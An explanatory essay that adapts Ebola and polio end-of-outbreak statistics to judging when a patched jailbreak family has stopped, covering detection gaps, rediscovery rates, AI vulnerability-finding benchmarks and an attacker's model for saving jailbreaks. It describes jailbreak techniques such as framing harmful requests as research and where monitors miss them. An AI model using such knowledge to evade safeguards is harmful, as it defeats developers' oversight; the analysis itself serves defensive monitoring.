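Liberia declared its Ebola outbreak over three times before it had actually ended. The first declaration came on 9 May 2015. A new cluster appeared in Margibi County 51 days later, on 29 June, and lasted until 3 September, according to *Enhancing Ebola Virus Disease Surveillance and Prevention in Counties Without Confirmed Cases*. Another flare-up followed in November, and a third in the spring of 2016.

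The first flare-up more likely came from someone who had recovered but still carried the virus than from a chain of transmission that health workers had missed. *Persistence and Sexual Transmission of Filoviruses* describes seven infections in one Liberian community, Needowein, in June and July 2015. The virus differed by a single genetic letter from one that doctors had sampled nine months earlier in another community. A virus that spends nine months passing from person to person normally picks up more changes than that.

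Cases also reappeared in Liberia's neighbours after the announced end of transmission. WHO announced on 14 January 2016 that transmission had stopped across West Africa, and Sierra Leone confirmed a new case the next day. In Guinea, a cluster was detected 76 days after the announced end of its outbreak. *Systematic Review of Important Viral Diseases in Africa* reports that investigators traced the cluster to a survivor whose semen still contained the virus and who had had sexual contact with the first person to die.

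*Ebola Virus Infection Associated with Transmission from Survivors* (Den Boon, Marston and colleagues, 2019) describes 13 such events from the West African epidemic. Five were probably sexual, and the route of the other eight is unknown. Two happened more than a year after the survivor recovered. Detection was poor even though the region had just been through the largest Ebola epidemic ever. In ten of the events, doctors diagnosed the first known patient only after death, or other people had already died of what was probably Ebola. Eight of the newly infected people had seen a health worker before anyone tested them.

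The estimates wrongly assume that old cases stop being infectious after a few weeks. Survivors were a hidden reservoir of infection, but an estimator with a 50-day cut-off sets their risk of transmission to zero. The risk from any one survivor was small. More than 10,000 people survived, so 13 events is roughly one for every 800 survivors, though Den Boon and colleagues think their list is incomplete and could not determine how the risk changes over time.

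At that rate, an outbreak that leaves 20 survivors has a 2% or 3% chance of a late transmission, and an epidemic that leaves 10,000 is almost certain to have several. This probably explains why the West African epidemic restarted after it ended, while small outbreaks tend not to. Hart and colleagues' figures of 0.12% and 0.01% are far below the risk that even 20 survivors would add, so they are best read as the risk from ordinary transmission alone.

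WHO's January 2016 announcement covered only known chains of transmission. It did not rule out further cases, and another was reported within a day.

### A return after almost five years

In January 2021 a nurse in Gouéké, in southern Guinea, fell ill. Doctors diagnosed malaria and salmonella, and she died before anyone suspected Ebola. Her husband and other relatives who had attended her funeral then fell ill. Guinea declared an outbreak on 14 February. After 25 days without a new case, two more appeared in early April. Guinea declared the outbreak over on 19 June, having recorded 16 confirmed cases, 12 of them fatal.

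Keita and colleagues sequenced the virus from 12 patients and concluded that it had most probably lain dormant, or nearly so, in a survivor of the 2013–2016 epidemic. The virus carried ten mutations that had built up during that epidemic, so it descended from the virus that had infected people then. This ruled out a new infection from an animal, which is how researchers had assumed nearly all Ebola outbreaks begin. If the virus had kept spreading between people in the years since the epidemic, it should have gained about 95 further mutations, but it had gained only 12.

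They never identified that survivor. The nurse had no known history of Ebola. Twenty-five of her more distant relatives had caught it in the earlier epidemic and five had survived, but she had apparently had no recent contact with them. She might have caught it from a patient she saw informally, or relapsed after a mild infection years earlier. The genetic evidence suggests that the new outbreak was only weeks old when doctors found it, so a long hidden chain of transmission is unlikely.

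Here the virus returned far later than anything in the data available when the epidemic ended. Until then, the longest known persistence in semen was about 500 to 700 days. Even a modeller in 2016 who allowed for sexual transmission over two years would have declared the epidemic over too early. If the modeller had known to expect one late transmission among the estimated 17,000 survivors, P0 would have been exp(−1), or 37%, and would have stayed there for years. No authority could keep emergency measures in place that long, which is a good reason to limit declarations to known chains of transmission and keep watching afterwards.

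Like Guinea, the DRC has had a resurgence after a long gap. In August 2022 a woman died of Ebola in Beni, in the east of the country, and laboratories linked her virus genetically to an outbreak that had ended two years earlier. *Public health round-up* quotes WHO's regional director as saying that resurgences were becoming more frequent in the DRC. One would expect this as the number of survivors grows.

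### Polio, where most infections are invisible

Most people with Ebola become seriously ill, but among people without immunity, wild polio paralyses only about one in 200 of those infected with type 1, one in 1,150 with type 3 and one in 1,900 with type 2. The main polio surveillance system looks for paralysis, so it misses nearly all infections even when it works perfectly.

Infection can therefore keep spreading through a long quiet period. If one infection in 200 causes a visible case, 200 infections produce no visible case 37% of the time, and it takes about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An infection lasts about two weeks, so a community with ten infected people at any moment has around 260 infections a year and a 27% chance of going a whole year without a paralysed child.

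In 1996, Eichner and Dietz used random simulations of polio transmission to find how long a country must go without a case before it can declare the virus extinct with a chosen probability of error. The official standard for certifying a region polio-free is at least three years without a case, under good surveillance.

*Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* (Famulare, 2015) tried to replace the three-year rule of thumb with an estimate for one country. At the time, Nigeria's last known case of wild poliovirus type 1 was in July 2014. The model simulates random changes in the number of infected people, with growth rates that match Nigeria's past cases, until the virus dies out or paralyses somebody. Among the simulations with no new case by a given date, the share in which the virus has died out is the probability of elimination.

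On 31 March 2015, that probability was 84% for wild type 1 and above 99% for wild type 3, which had caused its last case in 2012. Famulare also calculated a worst case for type 1, in which surveillance finds only half of paralysed children and R averages exactly 1. An R of 1 lets the virus circulate longest without a detected case, because with a higher R it soon paralyses someone and with a lower R it dies out. Even in this worst case, the probability would reach 93% by the end of 2015 if no case appeared. Famulare thought it would then be reasonable to conclude that Africa was free of wild polio.

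Nigeria detected no wild polio cases in 2015, and WHO took it off the list of countries with endemic polio after a year without one. Then, in July and August 2016, wild poliovirus type 1 paralysed four children in Borno, a north-eastern state with an armed insurgency. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the closest known relative of these viruses had last appeared in Borno in 2013. The four viruses also differed enough from one another to indicate separate, long periods of undetected transmission.

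One miss doesn't refute a probability of 93%, since 7% of such estimates should fail, but this miss has a known cause. One of the premises Famulare lists for the model is that surveillance is equally likely to detect a case wherever it occurs. That premise failed in Borno, where about half of all settlements had been out of reach of polio workers for two years. Areas held by insurgents had had no vaccination or surveillance. Two of the four children came from families that had left such areas, and health workers found all four cases in places they could reach.

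The worst case allowed for missing half of all cases, but it assumed the misses were spread evenly, which makes a large difference. Suppose ten children become paralysed. If surveillance has a 50% chance of finding each of them, the chance of missing all ten is about one in 1,000. If it instead finds every case in one half of the country and none in the other, and all ten children live in the second half, it will miss them all. Both systems could have a sensitivity of 50%. New Zealand's five-day result also assumes evenly spread misses, which was more reasonable there because no part of the country was closed to health workers.

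Surveillance in Borno also varied over time. Reports of sudden limb weakness in children, which doctors investigate as possible polio, rose from 354 in 2015 to 614 in 2016 as health workers gained access and looked harder. Reviewers found inconsistent reporting even in some places that had been accessible throughout, so the insurgency was not the only cause of uneven surveillance.

The model did better on two other polio strains. Famulare had judged it unlikely that Nigeria was free of vaccine-derived type 2, a strain that develops when the weakened virus in oral vaccine spreads long enough to become dangerous again. A child fell ill with it in May 2015, close to the middle of the predicted range of dates. The type 3 estimate also seems to have been right. *Descriptive epidemiology of poliomyelitis cases due to wild poliovirus* (Bammeke, Adamu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Africa was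 certified free of wild polio in August 2020, with Nigeria the last country to stop transmission.

The crude three-year rule did better than the estimate for type 1, because only two years had passed when the Borno cases appeared. Famulare had recommended keeping the rule as the standard for certification. Its advantage was partly luck, though, since a virus could stay for more than three years within an area nobody can enter, and two of the cases were found because families fled that area.

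A developer can have the same blind spot with a patched jailbreak. If it checks a random half of its traffic, it should soon detect a jailbreak family that is still in regular use. Checking every conversation in its own app and none on another company's platform that runs the same model also covers perhaps half of the traffic, but people could then use the family on that platform indefinitely without producing a recorded case.

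## Adapting the calculation to techniques that can be reinvented

A patched jailbreak family can come back if someone shares a prompt that still works or invents a new one. Sharing a prompt is a bit like infection, and the renewal model can be adapted to it. Inventing a new one is more like an imported case, which end-of-outbreak estimates leave out, so it needs a separate calculation.

### How the epidemic terms translate

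| In an outbreak | In a jailbreak family | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One successful use on the patched system | One person can produce thousands in a day |
| Reproduction number (R) | Average number of further successful uses that one use causes, through copying | One public post can reach everybody, and a private user passes on nothing |
| Generation interval | Time between a successful use and the uses copied from it | It has no upper limit |
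| Imported case | Independent discovery | There is no border to watch, and discovery is hard to tell from copying |
| Detection probability | Chance that the developer notices and records a successful use | It is probably lowest for the people who most want to hide |

Even counting cases is difficult. A script can repeat one working prompt thousands of times, so the developer would do better to group uses by person. It also has to decide which answers were harmful. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, attacked models from four companies and used an AI model to grade the answers. They checked 600 of the grades by hand and found that the automated grading missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. Missed jailbreaks make a quiet period look longer than it is, and false alarms interrupt it. With a 2.3% false-alarm rate, a developer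 that graded 1,000 failed attempts a month would record about 23 false cases and never see a quiet month, unless somebody checked each apparent case.

*Do Anything Now* (2023) offers a rough guide to the generation interval, though it measured lags between platforms rather than between people. It tracked groups of similar jailbreak prompts across Reddit, the chat platform Discord and various websites. Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One group that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The delay may have been deliberate, since users asked one another not to post the prompts publicly in case someone detected them. A developer that watched only Reddit and the websites would have seen no trace of that group for more than three months.

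Imported cases are the hardest part of the outbreak calculation to adapt to jailbreaks. The simulated users in *JailbreaksOverTime* only copy prompts from a public list, but real attackers also rework ideas. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from public sources but rewrote them, because they expected companies to have patched any exact prompt that circulated widely.

Someone who does this has copied an idea but not a working jailbreak. For the calculation, this counts as independent discovery, because a published description of the idea stays available indefinitely.

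Some ideas are also easy to think of. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues gave 48 students two hours each to attack an Italian language model. Of these, 36 used the same technique, presenting a harmful request as part of something harmless, such as academic research. The students may have heard of it on the course they shared, so their attempts can't be counted as 36 independent discoveries. But an idea that three quarters of a class try within two hours is unlikely to disappear because one prompt stops working. Security researchers often repeat one another's finds too. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions to programmes that pay for reports of software flaws.

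Giarrusso and colleagues also showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded. It recognised 66% of them as jailbreak attempts without help and 78% with a list of known techniques. It missed 20% of the conversations both times, compared with the roughly 7% expected if the two sets of misses were unrelated. Some jailbreaks are therefore hard to recognise, and checking again often doesn't help. The detection probability could be lower still on a patched system, where these jailbreaks have already got past the classifier.

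### Copying dies out, but discovery need not

With both sources included, the forecast becomes:

Expected cases today = R × (infectiousness of past cases today) + ν

Here ν (nu) is the average number of independent discoveries per day. Plank and colleagues could leave out the equivalent term for New Zealand because the country put arriving travellers in government-managed quarantine from 10 April 2020. A developer has no comparable way to stop people from rediscovering a technique, so the term has to stay in the calculation.

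The chance of no cases over the next H months is then roughly

exp(−R × γ) × exp(−ν × H)

where γ is the infectiousness remaining in past cases, as before, and ν is now a monthly rate. During a quiet period γ shrinks and the first factor rises towards 1. The second factor stays the same however long the quiet period lasts. If people discover a working jailbreak once a year on average, it is 61% for a horizon of six months, 37% for a year and less than 1% for five years. With no time limit it is zero. As long as ν stays above zero, then, the chance that there will never be another case is zero, and a developer can only claim that a family is over for some stated period.

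The value of ν depends on the model and on how hard people search. Timm and colleagues tried random combinations of known techniques and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons. Finding one on Grok 4.5 cost about $58, and they found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A patch or a loss of interest can lower ν, but cheaper search would raise it.

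### Estimating the discovery rate from a quiet period

A developer that doesn't know ν can start with a range of plausible values and narrow it as quiet months go by. The model below illustrates this with invented inputs and is not an established method for jailbreaks. It assumes that copying has already died out and that discoveries occur independently at a constant average rate.

The range of values for ν is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. This is roughly the knowledge someone would have after seeing a discoveries in b months. The developer notices each discovery with probability α (in this section α is the detection probability, not the shape parameter of the earlier formulas). For a given ν, the chance of seeing nothing for T months is exp(−α × ν × T). Multiplying the gamma distribution by this chance gives another gamma distribution, with the same shape and a rate of b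 + αT. Averaging exp(−ν × H) over the new distribution gives

Chance of no discovery within H = ((b + αT) / (b + αT + H))^a

This has the same form as Thompson and colleagues' formula for an uncertain R, with H in place of γ. Unlike γ, which shrinks to zero as the days pass, H stays constant.

The table uses a = 1 and b = 1 month, so the developer initially expects about one discovery a month but considers much lower rates plausible. The quiet period and the horizon are both six months.

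| | Every discovery detected (α = 1) | One in ten detected (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no discovery in the next six months | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Chance that nothing was missed during the quiet period | 1 | 0.23 |
| Chance of both | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Quiet months needed for the first row to reach 0.95 | 113 | 1,130 |

Before the quiet period, the chance of no discovery in the next six months was 0.14. After six quiet months, the chance of no discovery in the following six rises to 0.54 if every discovery is detected, but only to 0.21 if 10% are. With 10% detection, somebody has probably already found a working jailbreak.

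Even with perfect detection, reaching 95% takes more than nine years, because when a = 1, b + αT must be 19 times the horizon. A developer is unlikely to keep a model in service for nearly that long. Even 95% confidence about only the next month would require 18 quiet months.

The result also depends heavily on the starting range, because six quiet months are too little evidence to outweigh it. With a and b both set to 0.5, the developer still expects one discovery a month, but the first figure in the table rises from 0.54 to 0.72. With both set to 2, it falls to 0.33. A developer could base a and b on how often its earlier patched families came back, if it noticed when they did.

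These figures are probably too optimistic because they assume a constant rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a similar problem with a nuclear plant's safety system and found that treating tests as independent can make a run without failures look like much stronger evidence than it is. Jailbreak discoveries could well come in waves, for example after a new model is released or a new technique becomes popular, so six quiet months might be a single lull. If those six months provided only as much evidence as one independent month, the 0.54 would fall to 0.25.

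### Why missed discoveries matter more than missed infections

In New Zealand, assuming that health workers detected 40% of infections rather than all of them delayed the end-of-outbreak date by only five days. In this model, the same change in the detection rate multiplies the wait by 2.5, from 113 months to more than 280.

A missed infection can lead to others, and each of those gives doctors another chance to notice the chain. If it leads to five more and doctors detect 40% of cases, they have a 92% chance of detecting at least one of the five. In New Zealand, hidden infections were also declining along with the recorded ones. But a person who discovers a jailbreak and tells nobody may leave no later cases to find, and the quiet period doesn't make further discoveries less likely.

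Heavy use of a jailbreak would make it more likely that the developer notices. If the developer detects 10% of uses and each detection is independent, it has an 88% chance of noticing someone who uses a jailbreak 20 times. But GPT-5's overlapping misses suggest that detections are not independent, and a monitor that misses a jailbreak once may miss it all 20 times. In the formula, α should be the chance of ever noticing a discovery, not the chance of noticing each use.

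### Allowing for a family that really is finished

In the model so far, ν is always above zero, but a patch might remove the weakness that a whole family depends on. The developer can allow for this by giving some starting probability to ν being exactly zero.

With a starting probability of 0.5, six quiet months raise the probability that the family is finished to 0.88 if the developer detects every discovery, but only to 0.62 if it detects one in ten. The calculation compares the probability of a quiet period if the family is finished, which is 1, with the probability if it is unfinished. When a = 1, the latter is b / (b + αT), which is 0.14 with perfect detection. With 10% detection it is 0.63, so an unfinished family would usually appear quiet too.

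Including the possibility that the family is finished raises the chance of no discovery in the next six months from 0.54 to 0.94 with perfect detection, and from 0.21 to 0.70 with 10% detection. Much of that increase comes from the starting probability of 50%, which is an invented number. If the starting probability is 10%, the chance that the family is finished after six quiet months is 0.44 with perfect detection and 0.15 with 10% detection.

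Aircraft software raises the same problem, because nobody can test it for as many flights as it will make. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of completing n flights without a failure as

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n

where p is the chance that the software has no faults and q is the chance of failure on each flight if it has some. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. For a very long future, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the guaranteed chance of survival falls to the probability that the software has no faults, given its record so far. If the record contains even one failure, it falls to zero. In the same way, one confirmed case on the patched system shows that the jailbreak family was not finished. The developer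 can patch again, but it should then start with a lower probability that the new patch has worked.

Rushby and colleagues also handle an unknown q cautiously, by using the single value that gives the worst prediction. Doing the same for ν, with the 50% starting probability, lowers the 0.94 to 0.83 and the 0.70 to 0.60. The worst rates are about one discovery every seven months with perfect detection and one every two months with 10% detection. These rates are slow enough to go unnoticed during the quiet period but fast enough to matter in the next six months.

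In aviation, the value of p comes from checks on how engineers built the software. The standard that Rushby and colleagues discuss sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Developers have no comparable list for patches, but they could at least ask what a patch changed. Removing a product feature that the family depends on might justify a high starting probability, but retraining the model on the prompts that people happened to report would not.

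They also suggest a practical way to avoid the long waits. Certifiers can't get enough evidence to cover an aircraft's whole lifetime, so they need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six. A developer could renew its claim about a jailbreak family in the same way. In the example with a 50% starting probability, a second quiet six months would raise the probability from 0.94 to 0.98 with perfect detection, and from 0.70 to 0.77 with 10% detection. Renewal works well for aircraft because people notice when software fails in flight, but it would add little for a jailbreak family that the developer can rarely detect.

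### Testing for extinction from a record of sightings

Ecologists have a simpler test that needs no starting probabilities. It uses the dates of past sightings of a species to judge whether the gap since the last one is surprisingly long. Smith and Solow's *Missing and presumed lost* describes it as a replacement for fixed rules, such as declaring a species extinct after 50 years without a sighting.

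The test starts from the assumption that the species still exists and that people see it at a constant average rate. Each sighting is then equally likely to fall at any point in the record. The chance that one sighting falls no later than the actual last one is the time of the last sighting divided by the total time. For all n sightings to do so, the chance is

p = (time of last sighting / total time)^n

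Smith and Solow apply it to the Caribbean monk seal, for which they list sightings in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. Counting from the first sighting, there were four more in the 96 years to 2011, the last of them after 37 years. This gives (37/96)^4, or 0.022, so a gap this long would be unlikely if the seal still existed and people were seeing it as often as before. If sightings were already becoming rarer before they stopped, a different version of the test gives 0.17, which is much weaker evidence of extinction.

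If a jailbreak family had ten reports in 12 months, the last just before the patch, and none in the next six months, the probability of a gap that long at a constant reporting rate is (12/18)^10, or 0.017. By the usual 5% standard, this is strong evidence that something changed. The version of the calculation that allows for a declining rate gives about 0.06 if the ten reports were evenly spaced.

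However, the test can't show what changed. Smith and Solow point out that the sighting rate depends roughly on the number of animals multiplied by the effort people make to see them. A patch can affect both, because it may stop the jailbreaks from working and may also lead researchers to stop looking for a problem they believe is fixed. At the old rate, the developer would expect five reports in six months. If the patch cut successful use by 90%, the developer would expect half a report and would see none 61% of the time. If use continued as before and reporting fell by 90%, the figures would be the same. The 0.017 is evidence only against the possibility that both continued unchanged, which few people would have believed after a patch.

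The ten reports also have to be independent. Several researchers may have submitted reworded copies of one prompt, and Timm and colleagues correct for such redundant jailbreaks when they estimate costs. If the ten reports came from only three separate discoveries, p would be (12/18)^3, or 0.30, and the quiet period would not be surprising.

### How wide a family is

All these calculations need a rule for which jailbreaks belong to the family, and researchers draw the boundaries differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) has four families, divided into eight categories and then 17 mechanisms. Giarrusso and colleagues use seven families. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, has 22 attack families.

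The choice can decide whether a family passes the threshold. If the starting range for ν in the earlier example covers all jailbreaks and the 17 mechanisms contribute equally and independently, six quiet months with perfect detection give each mechanism a 96% chance of no discovery in the next six months, enough to pass a 95% threshold. The chance is 93% for each of the eight categories and 86% for each of the four families. Under any grouping, the chance that no jailbreak of any kind appears is 54%. A developer could therefore declare all 17 mechanisms over, one at a time, despite a 46% chance of a new jailbreak in the next six months.

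A narrow definition has the opposite effect on the sighting test. If a narrower family accounts for only two of the ten reports, including the last one, p is (12/18)^2, or 0.44, instead of 0.017. In both calculations a narrow family has fewer expected cases, which makes a new case less likely but also makes a quiet period weaker evidence that the patch worked.

Jailbreaks that combine several ideas can also make a quiet period seem longer than it is. Maple and colleagues give each attack a single label, according to its main mechanism, which makes results easier to reproduce and suits a benchmark. But someone might use a patched idea as a minor part of a new jailbreak. A developer using single labels would then record the success under another family, and the patched family's quiet period would continue.

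Such combinations are common. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled most conversations with more than one technique, and the counts for their seven families add up to 2,296 across 1,364 conversations. Timm and colleagues estimate that their 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Prompt injection is a related attack in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions that an application or user has given a model. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found in *SoK* that these attacks also usually combine several techniques drawn from a few mechanisms. *BLINDSPOT* describes each family along six dimensions, including where the attack enters the system and how it develops over time, on the grounds that a single label would lose important distinctions.

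For an end-of-outbreak estimate, it is probably safer to count a successful jailbreak towards every family whose idea it uses. This will interrupt more quiet periods, sometimes wrongly, because the patched idea may have contributed nothing to the success. The developer can check by removing that idea from the prompt and trying again. The developer should also define the family's boundaries before the quiet period starts, to avoid excluding an inconvenient success by assigning it to a different family afterwards.

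## What software vulnerabilities show about rediscovery and stockpiling

The previous section used made-up discovery rates because nobody appears to have measured how often people reinvent a patched jailbreak. Security researchers have measured a similar rate for ordinary software, which is how often people find a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) that somebody else already knows about. The rate was about 6% a year in one of the two main studies, and between 11% and 22% for most of the software in the other. Much of the difference comes from whose flaws the researchers counted and how they counted them.

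### How often two people find the same flaw

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the records of a private group that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. By the end of the period, outsiders had found and disclosed about 40% of the flaws. A group with a stockpile would discard exploits as their flaws were disclosed, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share that outsiders exposed in shorter periods. The median was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods.

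They also estimated how long exploits last, using the 127 with suitable records, and found an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software clearly predicted which would last. A model with a constant risk of exposure fitted the lifetimes reasonably well, which gives some support to the constant discovery rate in the previous section. However, there were signs that the rate varied from year to year.

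In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the developers' own records instead. They included only serious flaws and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
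| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The first version of the study gave rediscovery rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. Some of the Chrome duplicates were repeat reports of the same flaw by one person or by Google's automated testing tool, so the researchers checked them by hand. Anyone counting rediscovered jailbreaks would need to check duplicates the same way.

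Within three months of the first report, 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws had been reported again, compared with Ablon and Bogart's figure of 0.87% for 90 days. Herr and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the studies' different data and questions. They looked for any two parties who had reported the same flaw, whereas Ablon and Bogart compared one private group's exploits with what the public found. That group may have looked for different flaws and used different methods than people who hunt for rewards.

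Part of the difference, though, probably comes from how the rates were calculated. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13% of exploits die each year, more than twice the 5.76%. Both figures come from the same group's records, but the lower one is a median over many periods, and its stock includes exploits of unknown status and flaws that disappeared when a company rewrote its code. A median is also a poor measure for short periods. For 30-day periods it was zero, because no exploit died in at least half of them. If the 13% is the better figure, the two studies are not very far apart.

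Both probably underestimate how often people rediscover flaws, since neither can count a second finder who says nothing. Herr and colleagues can also count only second reports that arrive before the fix becomes public, because people have little reason to send one afterwards. Records can also be wrong. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

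For a patched jailbreak family, the long lifetimes are more worrying than the rediscovery rates. Suppose someone privately holds a working jailbreak that is as hard for others to find as these exploits were. With an average life of 6.9 years, it would have a 93% chance of going six months without an outsider exposing it. Six quiet months would therefore be almost no evidence that such a jailbreak doesn't exist.

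### When AI does the searching

Both studies predate AI models that could find serious vulnerabilities, and rediscovery now seems to be much more common in some places. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), says reports to the project's private security list had grown from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by April 2026. Duplicates, which he says had never happened before, were arriving daily. The project now tells people in its documentation to treat any bug they find with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blames this on different people using the same tools, according to TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable*.

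None of this evidence gives a rediscovery rate. Experiments do, but their results disagree. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search twelve parts of Windows for flaws, with no hint of where to look. The models found previously unknown flaws 110 times. In 77 of these cases, another model had already inspected the same function (a small block of code) and never reported a flaw there.

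In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) made the task easier by giving ten small, cheap models the files that contained 95 flaws, all originally found by their company's own AI system. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts. When the models had a short briefing on each program, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten and 11 by none. Most of the 21 were in web applications, and most of the 11 were in C code. An average rediscovery rate can therefore hide a mixture of flaws that almost anyone would find and flaws that almost nobody would.

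The models were also inconsistent. When a model found a flaw, 62% of the time it did so in only some of its four identical attempts. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reported more consistent results on small JavaScript programs, where 85% of the known flaws that models found appeared in all five identical scans. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six bugs associated with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and the best one found the intended bug in only 5 of 18 attempts.

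*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes the fair objection that finding a known bug again is easier than finding it unaided, because someone has already narrowed the search. Tests that supply the right files therefore probably overstate how often any one searcher would find the same flaw. But there can be many searchers, and if 500 people each run a search with a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw, about ten will find it. This may be why duplicates are so common on the Linux list even though individual models miss so much.

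The same could happen with jailbreaks if attackers start using the same automated tools. The discovery rate would then depend less on how clever the idea is than on how many people run the tool, and it could jump when a better tool comes out. A quiet period before that release would be little help in predicting the discovery rate after it.

### Saving a jailbreak for a stronger model

Someone who finds a jailbreak may also choose not to use it yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* has a two-part toy model of that choice.

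The first is the chance that the jailbreak still works after a delay of Δ months. This halves every h months, because the developer may improve its safeguards, someone else may report the technique, or it may fail on newer models. The second is what the jailbreak is worth if it does still work. AI models keep getting more capable, and the model assumes that each doubling of capability adds one more unit of value. If a jailbreak would earn an attacker $100 today, it would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The time per doubling is τ (tau). The expected value of waiting is then

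2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Waiting pays for as long as the value grows by a larger percentage each month than the chance of survival falls. The value grows at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ), which slows down as the delay gets longer, while survival falls at a constant rate of ln 2/h. The two are equal when

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ

In this model, a jailbreak lasts h/ln 2 on average, so the rule is to wait for one average lifetime minus one doubling time. If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

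The post uses 4.3 months for τ, which is roughly the doubling time that METR, a research organisation, has measured for the length of tasks AI models can complete. The post doesn't estimate h, so the values below are only examples.

| Half-life h | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | under a day | 99% | 1.0 times |
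| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

With a half-life of a year, then, a quiet period shorter than 13 months would be no evidence against a rational attacker.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. With a half-life of six months, waiting gains only 22%, and an attacker might well prefer the certain reward. If there were also an equal risk that the attacker's own plans fell through, the effective half-life would drop to three months and waiting would not be worthwhile. The assumption about value matters even more. If value doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of growing by one unit, an attacker with a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always do better by waiting longer and would never use the jailbreak. The post notes that value could grow faster or slower than it assumes.

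Stockpiling is also an assumption. The post argues, by analogy with software exploits, that some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be saving jailbreaks, but it gives no observed example. The analogy is reasonable for the motive to stockpile, since Ablon and Bogart's data came from a group that did keep exploits secret, some of them for years. It is weaker for the half-life. Putting their 6.9-year average lifetime into the formula gives a delay of six and a half years, and few AI models stay in service that long. Exploits that the group bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, which would give a delay of about a year. The shorter lifetime may be a better guide to jailbreaks that several people know about, though it comes from very few exploits.

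If people save jailbreaks, they would probably use them soon after a more capable model comes out, not at random times. A developer should therefore be wary of relying on a quiet period that falls entirely between two releases.

### When the search learns from its finds

A developer that runs its own search knows exactly how many attempts have failed, without relying on other people to report theirs, but it can still misread the result.

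Software testers have studied this in fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and records which ones cause crashes or reach new code. They want to know the residual risk, which is the chance that a flaw remains that more of the same fuzzing would find. *STADS* reports that the chance of the next input revealing something new is a useful indicator of that risk. An estimate from one run also held up fairly well for other runs of the same length on the same program, with the same fuzzer and starting inputs. It might not hold for someone using a different tool.

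Estimators like Good–Turing assume that the method of choosing inputs stays fixed. But most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations on it, so the chance of finding a flaw should rise as the run goes on. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls the resulting error adaptive bias, which is the subject of *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021).

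Suppose 10,000 tests turn up ten kinds of failure, each of them once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. But if nine of the ten appeared in the last 1,000 tests, after the search became better targeted, the recent rate is 0.9%. The estimate is nine times too low because it includes the tests from before the search improved.

*STADS* found that this bias has a large effect at the start of a run and shrinks as new discoveries become rarer. That is reassuring for a long run with one tool, but discoveries don't always slow down steadily. In the Windows experiment by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 51 flaws in the first third of its budget and 22 in the second. Extrapolating the decline at the same pace would have predicted about ten in the last third, but the model found 43. The same method would have worked well for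 xAI's Grok 4.7, which found 18, then 6, then 1. Nothing in the first two thirds showed which model was about to run out of flaws it could find. The rebound may have had causes other than learning, but it would have misled a tester either way.

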